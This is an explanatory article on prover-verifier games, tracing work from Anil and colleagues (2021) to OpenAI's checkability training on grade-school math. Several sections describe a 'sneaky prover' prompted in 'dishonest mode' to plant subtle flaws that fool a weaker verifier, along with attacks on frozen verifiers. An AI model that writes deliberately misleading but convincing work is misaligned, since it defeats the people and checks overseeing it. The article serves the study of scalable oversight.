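# Training AI models to write solutions that weaker verifiers can check

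## What it means for a weaker verifier to check an answer

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write more text. The strongest ones now solve hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which students write full proofs, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform. Somebody still has to check a model's solutions, and that person may well know less than the model. One line of research tries to make checking easier by training a strong model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a weaker checker, the *verifier*, can judge. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) set out this arrangement for machine learning, with a verifier that people trust and a prover that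 they do not. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied it to language models and grade-school mathematics.

### Shawna's father

OpenAI's post *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) has a small example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

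The post also gives two wrong solutions, which the prover wrote in a role that rewarded it for misleading the verifier. One, from the first round of training, is correct until the last line, which gives 5 × 9 as 36. The other, from the third round, gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75.

Suppose a reader has less than a minute. Anyone who knows the five times table can catch the 36 without looking at the problem again. The 75 is harder to catch because both multiplications are right. The solution correctly states that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, but then multiplies by five. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept the solution. To catch the error, the reader has to compare each calculation with the sentence meant to justify it, so both need to appear close together on the page.

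Correct solutions also differ in how easy they are to check. Before it was trained for checkability, the prover wrote Shawna's age as 3² = 9. This is correct, but the reader has to work out that one 3 is Aliya's age and the other comes from "three times". After five rounds of the training, the prover first restated that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, then wrote 3 × 3 = 9.

### Rewarding right answers

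A model's *chain of thought* is the working it writes before its answer. It helps the model as well as the reader. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) that one of their smaller models solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone.

Their problems came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems that they released with the paper. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The set stopped being a serious test of the best models some time ago. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that leading models scored about 95% and that about 5% of the problems contained errors, such as a number of cattle stalls that changes from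 ten to twenty partway through. The easiness is an advantage for studying how well people and small models check solutions. Almost any adult can tell whether a solution is right given enough time, so a failure to do so in a hurry is evidence about how clearly the solution is written.

Every GSM8K problem also has a single numerical answer, which a program can compare with the model's. This is convenient for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not favour working that anybody can follow. In a large experiment of this type, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI rewarded a model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set tags, but did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong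 high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's working was hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Kirchner and colleagues found a larger loss of this kind, which they call a *legibility tax*.

Kirchner and colleagues measure how strong or weak a model is by its pretraining compute, the amount of calculation that goes into its first, general training on text. In their main experiment, the prover had about a thousand times as much pretraining compute as the verifier. Researchers can choose the amount of compute in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what either model can do on a given problem.

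### Completeness and soundness

The verifier reads a problem *x* and a proposed solution *z*, and returns a *convincingness score* *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1. A higher score means that it rates the solution as more likely to be correct. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the solution's final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. Kirchner and colleagues then call a prover π checkable by the verifier *v* when two conditions hold:

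- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1. The prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every problem *x*, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0. The verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever of these provers wrote it.

*Checkability* combines the two, and it always depends on the verifier. A small model may be unable to check a solution that a graduate student can check.

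A verifier can easily have one property without the other. Suppose some verifiers must accept or reject each of 100 solutions, 50 of them correct and 50 wrong.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted (of 50) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 50) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lenient | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Strict | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
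| Good at both | 47 | 2 | 95 |

The lenient verifier is complete on this batch because it accepts every correct solution, but it is unsound because 20 of the 70 solutions it accepts are wrong. The strict verifier accepts only correct solutions, so it is sound on this batch, but it is incomplete because it rejects 20 correct ones. Both give the right verdict 80 times, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone relying on them.

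Anil and colleagues make the same point using recall and precision. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The lenient verifier has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 71%, while the strict one has a recall of 60% and a precision of 100%.

The even split between correct and wrong solutions matters because, without it, a verifier could score well without catching any errors. If a prover is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every solution will also be right 95% of the time.

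A deeper problem with the table is that no fixed batch of solutions can establish soundness. Completeness needs only one cooperative prover, but soundness covers every prover in the family, including those trying to deceive. For example, if 48 of the 50 wrong solutions contain slips like 5 × 9 = 36 and the other two are misreadings like the one that ends in 75, a verifier that checks only multiplication accepts just two wrong solutions and looks excellent. Once a prover learns to write misreadings, the verifier will accept all of them.

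Wrong solutions can fool a verifier even when nobody designed them to. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one their verifier ranked highest. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to decline. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which a wide enough search eventually finds.

Neural networks can't achieve perfect completeness and soundness, so Kirchner and colleagues set weaker requirements. The helpful prover, which is rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions. The verifier should also seldom accept wrong solutions from adversaries that have had a limited amount of training. They restrict these adversaries to the prover's own model family because they want to know whether one system can trust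 another of a known size, design and training method. That is a sensible question, but as they acknowledge, any claim of soundness then depends on how strong the attacks used to test it were.

### What legibility does not include

*Legibility* is how well a reader can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by reading them. The reader may be a person or a weak model, and a solution can be legible to one but not the other. To establish legibility, one therefore has to examine correct solutions and also test whether the reader would accept similar-looking incorrect ones.

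Testing whether a weaker verifier can check an answer is more demanding than asking whether readers like the explanation. The human judges in *Beyond Benchmarks* consistently found GPT-5.4's olympiad proofs easier to follow than those of other models. They said Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were difficult to parse. These remarks are useful, but they record impressions, and a reader can have a good impression of a wrong solution, such as the short, clear one that makes Shawna's father 75. Some researchers also use the word "legibility" for different measurements. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, measures length, repetition and backtracking, and tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a strong model's unfinished reasoning.

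A legible solution also need not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This was a false account of its computation but an adequate justification of the answer, since anyone can carry the 1 and see that the sum is 95.

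Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from *explainability*. An explanation in their sense describes the model's reasoning, good or bad, and may be extremely complicated. A legible solution lets the reader verify the result but need not show how the prover reached it. They add that a model's output can have either property without the other.

A reader who can check every line of a model's reasoning may still not know which lines the model needed to reach its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a chain of thought mattered to the final answer. They cut the reasoning off before and after the step, had the model finish it many times from each point, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model rechecked its work in two steps that read almost alike, but one made no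 difference and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. When capable language models were asked to pick out the steps that mattered, they beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that noise in the measurements would allow.

Faithfulness and legibility may nevertheless improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training aimed only at faithfulness raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average. But another language model produced those scores by rating how easy the reasoning was to follow, so they are better evidence about readability than about a reader's ability to catch mistakes.

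Finally, legibility is different from having the right answer. A bare "45" is correct but gives the reader nothing to check. Bad reasoning can also reach the right number. Suppose a solution swaps the two multipliers in the Shawna problem, making her 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 3 × 15 = 45. Both ages follow from misreadings, but the misreadings cancel. Kirchner and colleagues would count this solution as correct, because their grader looks only at the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions in the same way and noted that some of the "correct" ones contained flawed reasoning. But Kirchner and colleagues told their human checkers to evaluate the validity of the whole solution, so a careful checker who rightly rejected the swapped version would disagree with its label.

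### Small models in place of people

Researchers could help people follow a model's solutions by asking them which ones they find clear and rewarding those, but Kirchner and colleagues note that human feedback also has limitations. They give three reasons for using small models as verifiers. First, language models already help to judge the output of other language models, which scales better than relying on people alone. Second, researchers can vary the gap in compute between prover and verifier to study how it affects legibility, which is hard to do with human readers. Third, where human feedback on advanced systems is scarce, making solutions checkable by less capable models may make them somewhat more legible to people too.

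Only the last of these reasons bears on whether the method will help people read solutions. The others concern cost and experimental control, and would hold even if small models and people had trouble with entirely different things. Whether the benefit carries over to people has to be tested, and in the 2024 experiment it reportedly did for people checking solutions under a time limit.

All of this assumes that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Kirchner and colleagues say that many proposals for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, share this assumption. Cobbe and colleagues also relied on it, and their results give it some support. Adding a verifier improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger, and a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier.

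But from that last result, they suggested that a verifier that works well despite being so small may be using coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Such heuristics are often good enough to tell a model's honest mistakes from its correct solutions, but are much less useful against a prover that has learned what the heuristics are.

Grade-school problems also test the assumption only weakly. Checking the answer 45 means doing the same two multiplications that produced it, so the reader only avoids having to decide what to multiply. Checking can save much more work in harder subjects, where finding an approach may take most of the effort. But the verifier has to know enough to follow each step, and a model with a thousandth of the prover's compute may not know enough.

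## The prover-verifier game and what its equilibria guarantee

Anil and colleagues proposed training the verifier against a prover that can earn reward by fooling it. In one of their tasks, a verifier network must decide whether the single small plus sign in a grid of red and blue pixels is blue. The prover network sees the whole grid, but the verifier can examine only part of it, so it depends on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the plus is red.

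The prover-verifier game comes from *interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and soundness means that no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". In a classical interactive proof, a mathematician works out beforehand what the verifier should ask and what it should accept, but Anil and colleagues wanted neural networks to discover this themselves.

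Training adjusts each network to lower its *loss*, a number that is small when the network does what its designers reward. Let *x* be the picture, *z* the prover's message and *y* the true answer. The losses are:

- Verifier: *L*ᵥ = E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)]
- Prover: *L*ₚ = E[−log *p*("yes" | *x*, *z*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, and E is an average over pictures and messages. The formulas differ only in that the verifier's contains the true answer and the prover's always contains "yes". Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%. The prover's loss is then −log 0.9, or about 0.11, whatever the color of the plus. The verifier's loss is also 0.11 if the plus is blue, but it is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, if the plus is red. The two losses therefore fall together on blue pictures, which helps completeness, but on red ones lowering the prover's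 loss raises the verifier's, which makes soundness harder to achieve.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own strategy. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other player, the follower, will respond with the strategy that minimizes its own loss. For example, a teacher who publishes a marking scheme before an exam is a leader, and the students, who will write whatever the scheme rewards, are followers.

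A neural network's strategy is its full set of weights. Choosing a strategy fixes how the network will respond to every possible picture, not just its answer to one question.

Anil and colleagues considered eight versions of the game. The prover and verifier may choose their strategies at the same time, or either may go first. The instance, a particular picture and its correct answer, may appear before their choices, after them or, if the players take turns, between them. They assumed that at least one complete and sound verifier is available, and asked whether reaching an equilibrium guarantees finding such a verifier.

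| Order of events | Does every equilibrium give a complete and sound protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | None |
| Both players together, instance | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
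| Instance, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, both players together | No | Trivial verifier |

The *trivial verifier* arises whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the instance. If the plus is blue, "always say yes" has zero loss, and if it is red, "always say no" does. Both strategies ignore the prover, and neither helps with the next picture. A verifier that must choose its strategy before seeing the instance needs a single rule that works for every instance.

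*Flood-the-zone* is less obvious. Anil and colleagues named it after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true. Their proof uses a small game in which the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the right answer is "yes" only for 1. The prover can either report the input truthfully or always send an uninformative 2. If it commits to reporting truthfully, the verifier's best reply is to say "yes" only to a 1. The prover then has no loss when the input is 1 but an infinite loss when it is 0, because the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero. If the prover commits to always sending 2, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A prover that goes first therefore does best by always sending 2, which gives the verifier no information about the input.

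The result doesn't depend on the infinity in this example. A verifier that replies optimally gives "yes" an average probability of one half here, because half the answers are "yes". The prover's messages can't change that average. They can only move the probability towards 1 on some inputs and towards 0 on others. Because −log rises steeply near 0, the prover's loss always increases more on the inputs where the probability falls than it decreases on the inputs where the probability rises.

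When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, every complete and sound pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs. For example, the prover can send noise while the verifier ignores every message. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because a useful protocol requires both to change, so Anil and colleagues call this a *coordination problem*.

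Letting the verifier commit first removes this problem too. Suppose it commits to looking where the prover points and accepting only if it finds a blue plus there. The prover's best reply is to point to the blue plus if there is one. If there isn't, no message will make the verifier accept. The verifier's loss is therefore zero. A rule that wrongly rejects some blue pictures gives the verifier a positive loss. So does a rule that some message could fool, because the prover will find that message and send it. A verifier that anticipates this will switch to the complete and sound rule.

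Who should commit first in games of this kind depends on the rewards, and it isn't always the verifier. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a debate between two AI systems in which the prover commits first. A prover that always gives correct answers wins this debate against any opponent, and the method for constructing the opponent works only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

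### Two toy tasks and a frozen verifier

Training for a Stackelberg equilibrium means calculating how the follower would respond to each small change in the leader, which takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn and looked for a Nash equilibrium. Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so this search can find the right solution. It can also end in the coordination problem. They found that updating the verifier several times for each prover update helped, especially by keeping the verifier from ignoring messages early in training.

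A verifier's accuracy during training isn't enough to show that the search has succeeded, because the verifier may rely on a *tell*, an incidental feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they adjusted the messages directly, one instance at a time, to make the verifier as likely as possible to output "yes". These attacks match the two orders of play that work in theory. In the first attack, the prover chooses before the instance arrives, and in the second it chooses afterwards.

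The first test used a larger version of the game with inputs 0 and 1. The prover had 16 possible messages. It could not send "1" when the input was 0 or "0" when the input was 1, but it could send the other 14 messages for either input. The trained verifier learned to say "yes" only to a "1", and under both attacks it accepted every true case and rejected every false one. A second verifier, trained for comparison with a prover that always shared its goal, also accepted every true case, but under attack it accepted every false one as well. A prover and verifier that always cooperate can settle on any message as their code for "yes", including one that an attacker can send when the input is 0.

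The plus task, which used a 3×3 plus on a 10×10 pixel grid, gave nearly the same result. Training the prover further against the frozen verifier achieved nothing, and optimising the messages directly fooled the verifier on about 1% of red pictures. The cooperatively trained verifier again accepted everything. The networks also learned a procedure that a person can understand. The prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the position of the patch most likely to pass for one. In the second case, the verifier checked the patch and rejected it.

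These figures come from the best of four training runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best under attack. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The figures are good evidence that this kind of training can produce a robust verifier, but weaker evidence that it does so reliably. Anil and colleagues also note that a frozen verifier may still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

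### OpenAI's theorem

"How old is Shawna's father?" isn't a yes-or-no question, and every problem of this sort has a correct solution, so a prover that always argued for "yes" would have nothing false to defend. Kirchner and colleagues therefore gave one prover two roles: the helpful prover *h*, and a *sneaky prover* *s* that earns its reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier sees solutions from both in equal numbers. With *v* for its convincingness score and *c* for correctness (1 or 0), its utility is

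*R*ᵥ = −½ E[*l*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] − ½ E[*l*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

where the loss *l* is zero if the score equals the correctness and positive otherwise. The prover's reward is

*R*ₚ = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] + ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), 1 − *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

The second entry in *r*, which they call *q*, is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward has to meet two conditions:

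- The role condition: *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either is.
- The score condition: *r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

A simple reward that meets both conditions is 1 + *v* for a solution that fits the role and 0 for any other. The helpful prover would then earn 1.2 for a correct 45 that scores only 0.2, and nothing for a wrong 75 that scores 0.99. The sneaky prover would earn 1.99 for the same 75. (The reward that worked best in OpenAI's actual training departs from these conditions.)

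In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form part of a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. They assume that provers can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, that each problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that each problem has some chance of coming up.

If a verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound, they form an equilibrium with any sneaky prover that returns a wrong solution to every problem, because no player can gain by changing strategy. The verifier gives every helpful solution a 1 and every sneaky solution a 0, so its loss is already zero. The helpful prover already earns *r*(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover earns *r*(0, 1). Another wrong solution would also score 0, by soundness, and a correct solution would earn less,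 by the role condition.

The other direction assumes an equilibrium where the verifier's loss is zero. Suppose completeness fails on some problem. If the helpful prover's solution is wrong, the role condition implies that the prover could earn more by replacing it with a correct one, so this isn't an equilibrium. If the solution is correct but scores less than 1, the verifier's loss isn't zero. Both cases contradict the assumptions, so completeness must hold.

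Now suppose soundness fails, so that the verifier gives a positive score to some wrong solution, such as the misreading that makes Shawna's father 75. At the equilibrium, the sneaky prover can't be writing that solution, because a wrong solution with a positive score would add to the verifier's loss. If it is writing another wrong solution, which scores 0, the score condition means it could earn more by switching to the misreading. If it is writing a correct solution, the role condition means it could also earn more by switching. Either way, the players were not at an equilibrium.

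### Where real training departs from the theorem

This proof depends mostly on the sneaky prover. The verifier's loss covers only the solutions that the two provers write, so a loss of zero doesn't constrain the scores of other solutions. The sneaky prover rules out wrong solutions with positive scores because it could switch to any of them.

Real provers don't have that ability. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and can represent only some of the possible functions from problems to solutions. The proof also relies on changing the prover's solution to one problem without changing the others, but an update to a network's weights usually affects its solutions to many problems. If training never leads the sneaky prover to misread problems, a verifier that checks only the arithmetic can appear to be at equilibrium.

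Training also does not reach an exact equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues cannot guarantee finding one efficiently with neural networks, so they aim for an approximate local equilibrium, in which small changes bring little further gain. Anil and colleagues had warned that too little was known about approximate equilibria, and that a system used before it reached equilibrium might behave unexpectedly.

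The assumption that the verifier's loss can reach zero is the hardest to reconcile with a weak verifier. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, prove a similar theorem for a model that rewrites another model's solutions. They state that zero loss is possible because a perfect classifier would achieve it. A perfect classifier gives the right score to every conceivable solution. In grade-school mathematics, where correctness depends only on the final number, one could use it to find the answer by trying numbers until one passed, with little need for a prover.

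The proof also works under a weaker assumption. A verifier that accepts only correct solutions written in one clear style would also reach zero loss once the helpful prover had adopted that style. This is close to what Anil and colleagues assumed, and it is more reasonable to expect of a small model. But the theorem assumes this ability, so it can't show that a particular small model has it for a particular kind of problem.

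Kim and Lee also object to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness because it requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. A model may get some problems wrong and still write solutions to the others that a verifier can check. Kim and Lee's version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. This definition is better for judging how a solution is written, because it separates failing to solve a hard problem from writing an unclear solution to an easy one.

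### What happens when some error is allowed

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, challenge the link between equilibrium and proof. They allow for two kinds of error, since practical systems make mistakes. The *completeness error* is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim, and the *soundness error* is the highest probability that some prover gets a false claim accepted. They call a proof system *valid* if the two errors add up to less than 1, so a valid system only has to do better than guessing. A verifier that ignored the prover and accepted 30% of claims at random would have a completeness error of 0.7 and a soundness error of 0.3, which add up to exactly 1.

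They show in Proposition 7 that, with such errors allowed, equilibrium in the 2021 game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. In their example, the input is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the prover claims that it is odd. The verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 2 with probability 5/8, accepts 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts 3. None of the prover's three available strategies sends 1 for an even input.

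Suppose the prover sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. The verifier accepts every true claim, and no available strategy gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the system is valid. But if the prover instead sends 2 when the input is 2, its chance of fooling the verifier on that input rises from 3/8 to 5/8 and its loss falls by about a quarter, so the valid pair is not an equilibrium. This couldn't happen in the 2021 theorem, because the prover can't gain anything on false claims against a perfectly sound verifier.

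An equilibrium can also be invalid. If the input 3 is far more common than the others, the verifier can lower its average loss by reliably accepting 3s, even if that means accepting nearly everything. The players are then at equilibrium and the verifier's average loss is low, but its errors on the rarer inputs are too large.

Hammond and Adam-Day built this example by hand, with three strategies for each player, so it doesn't show how often real training goes wrong in this way. It also concerns the 2021 losses. The example doesn't contradict Theorem 1 of Kirchner and colleagues, because that theorem requires perfect completeness and soundness. But in practice they hope to achieve a low rate of error, which neither their theorem nor the 2021 one covers.

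The losses are averages, but soundness depends on the worst case, so Hammond and Adam-Day replace the averages. Let *W*(yes) be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and *W*(no) its highest on any false one. The verifier minimises *W*(yes) + *W*(no), and the prover minimises *W*(yes) − *W*(no). With these losses, they recover the result that a system is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. But nobody can measure these worst-case error rates from a sample of problems. Hammond and Adam-Day concede that optimising for the worst case is intractable in very complex settings, and they did not use their more advanced methods for it in their experiments.

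### One message or many rounds

In the 2021 game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day also let the verifier ask questions, which in theory lets it check much more.

With a single message that the verifier checks without any chance of error, a prover can prove claims in the class *NP*, which have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For the claim "this sudoku has a solution", the certificate is the completed grid, and in the picture task it is the position of a blue plus. By answering many rounds of questions, a prover can prove everything in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that this class is much larger than *NP*. It includes whether the first player can force a win in certain board games, for which nobody knows a short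 certificate, because a winning plan has to cover every reply.

Extra rounds alone don't let a verifier check claims beyond NP. If the verifier can never accept a false claim (zero soundness error), the record of one successful conversation is a proof, and the prover could have sent it as a single message. Such a system stays within NP, however long the conversation. To go beyond NP, the verifier has to ask random questions and allow a small chance of accepting a false claim, which it can reduce by asking more questions. If a false claim survives each round with probability one half, it survives 20 independent rounds with probability less than one in a million.

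Hammond and Adam-Day compared the protocols on pairs of small graphs, which are networks of about ten points joined by lines. The claim to be checked was that the two graphs were the same apart from the labels on their points. With several rounds, the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. Verifiers trained this way became almost perfect at recognising matching graphs, while those trained with the one-message protocol didn't improve. The question-and-answer method was probably easier for the networks to learn. The gap between NP and PSPACE can't explain the difference, because a single message could prove a match if it were long enough to pair up all the points. Protocols with several rounds also did best in a later test on computer code.

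Kirchner and colleagues had the prover send a single message, a complete written solution, and describe their training as closest to learning a protocol for NP. They expect more rounds would let the verifier learn from far fewer examples. But the results about NP and PSPACE assume a verifier that makes no mistakes in its checks, and a language model may lack the knowledge to ask a useful question or recognise a bad answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) studies many-round exchanges between language models not specially trained for the task. Because the theoretical guarantees do not automatically apply to such a verifier, the study tests whether its verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. On a set of difficult science questions, the strong results came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover over many rounds.

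## How OpenAI trained a strong model against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues replaced the small networks of the 2021 game with two language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They did not publish the models' sizes, but reported that in the main experiment one used about a thousand times as much pretraining compute as the other. According to OpenAI, both models had received a little supervised training on human-written mathematical derivations "but no extensive post-training".

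Their procedure, *checkability training*, runs in rounds. In each round, they train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then freeze it and train the prover against it. They add the prover's new solutions to the training data for the next round's verifier.

The training order follows the version of the game in which the verifier commits first. In theory the verifier anticipates how the prover will respond, but in practice it learns only from responses to earlier verifiers. Each new verifier is therefore prepared for tricks the prover has already used, but new ones may still fool it.

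### Problems and prompts

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. To keep a shortage of data from distorting the training, Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems, made in much the same way as those in *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a GSM8K question and asked for ten similar problems, each with a short program that calculates the answer. They discarded problems that were too short or had no numbers, and programs that would not run. They did not check the answers, because they had no correct ones to compare them with.

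Liu and colleagues also warn that some of these problems make mathematical sense but violate common sense. One of the two worked examples in OpenAI's prompt for the untrained prover is such a problem, and its solution correctly concludes that Maria's mother is 126.5 years old.

A language model therefore produced more than 90% of the "known" answers in this experiment, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be wrong. In a preliminary analysis, verifiers trained on synthetic problems showed no significant difference in test accuracy from those trained on real ones, which suggests that any errors did little harm.

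OpenAI randomly split the problems in half, training the prover on one half and the verifier on the other, so the verifier never trained on the problems used to train the prover. Otherwise, the verifier might have memorized the answers and scored solutions without checking the working.

The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. Both prompts ask for a detailed solution that explains every step, followed by the numerical answer on its own line. The sneaky prompt adds a paragraph headed "dishonest mode activated", which presents the deception as a study aid. It asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, tells the model not to point the flaw out, and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. During training, the prover gets each role with equal probability.

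The sneaky prompt contains the problem but not its answer, so the sneaky prover has to work out the right answer, at least implicitly, to be sure of giving a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues grade the final answers with SymPy, a software library for algebra.

### Training the verifier

In round 0, the verifier learns from the untrained prover's solutions, so the wrong ones contain only natural mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers in a similar way in 2021, on 100 solutions to each training problem.

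The theoretical verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. The trained one, *V*, can give any number, positive or negative. Training shows it two solutions to the same problem, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and adjusts it to lower this loss:

*L* = −E[log σ((*V*(*x*, *z*₁) − *V*(*x*, *z*₂)) · sign(*c*₁ − *c*₂))] + λ E[*V*(*x*, *z*)²]

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. (Kirchner and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign, but minimising the loss requires one.)

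In the Shawna problem, if the verifier gives the correct answer of 45 a score of 2 and the incorrect answer of 75 a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the first term is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is -1 and the term is about 1.31. Training reduces this term, which pushes the scores of correct solutions above those of incorrect ones. The term is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a similar use of comparisons, based on people's preferences instead of correctness.

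When both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, the sign is 0 and the first term equals log 2 whatever the scores, so the verifier learns nothing about correctness from that pair. This is one practical reason to balance the data. If half the solutions are correct, about half of random pairs contain one correct and one incorrect solution, but if 95% are correct, fewer than 10% do.

The second term keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, only the gap between the scores would count, so scoring the 45 at 12 and the 75 at 11 would give the same loss as scoring them at 2 and 1. The second term squares the scores, so 12 and 11 add far more to the loss than 2 and 1. For a gap of 1, the term is smallest when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The constant λ sets the term's weight, and Kim and Lee used 0.005 for a similar term in their own version of the game.

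Kirchner and colleagues also tried an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which uses a separate label, correct or incorrect, for each solution. Training went much the same way overall in preliminary experiments, and they kept the comparisons because those were easier to engineer.

### What passes from one round to the next

After round 0, the verifier trains on a mix of solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Each prover supplies equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and each earlier round contributes an equal share. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so new solutions replace some of the old ones.

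Keeping the old solutions helps keep the sneaky prover from cycling between the same kinds of errors. Suppose it has moved from arithmetic errors like 5 × 9 = 36 to misreadings like the one that ends in 75. A verifier trained only on the misreadings might never learn to check multiplication, and the next prover could go back to arithmetic errors.

How much weight to give the newest tricks is a matter of judgement. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so by round 3 the newest solutions made up 8/15 of the mixture.

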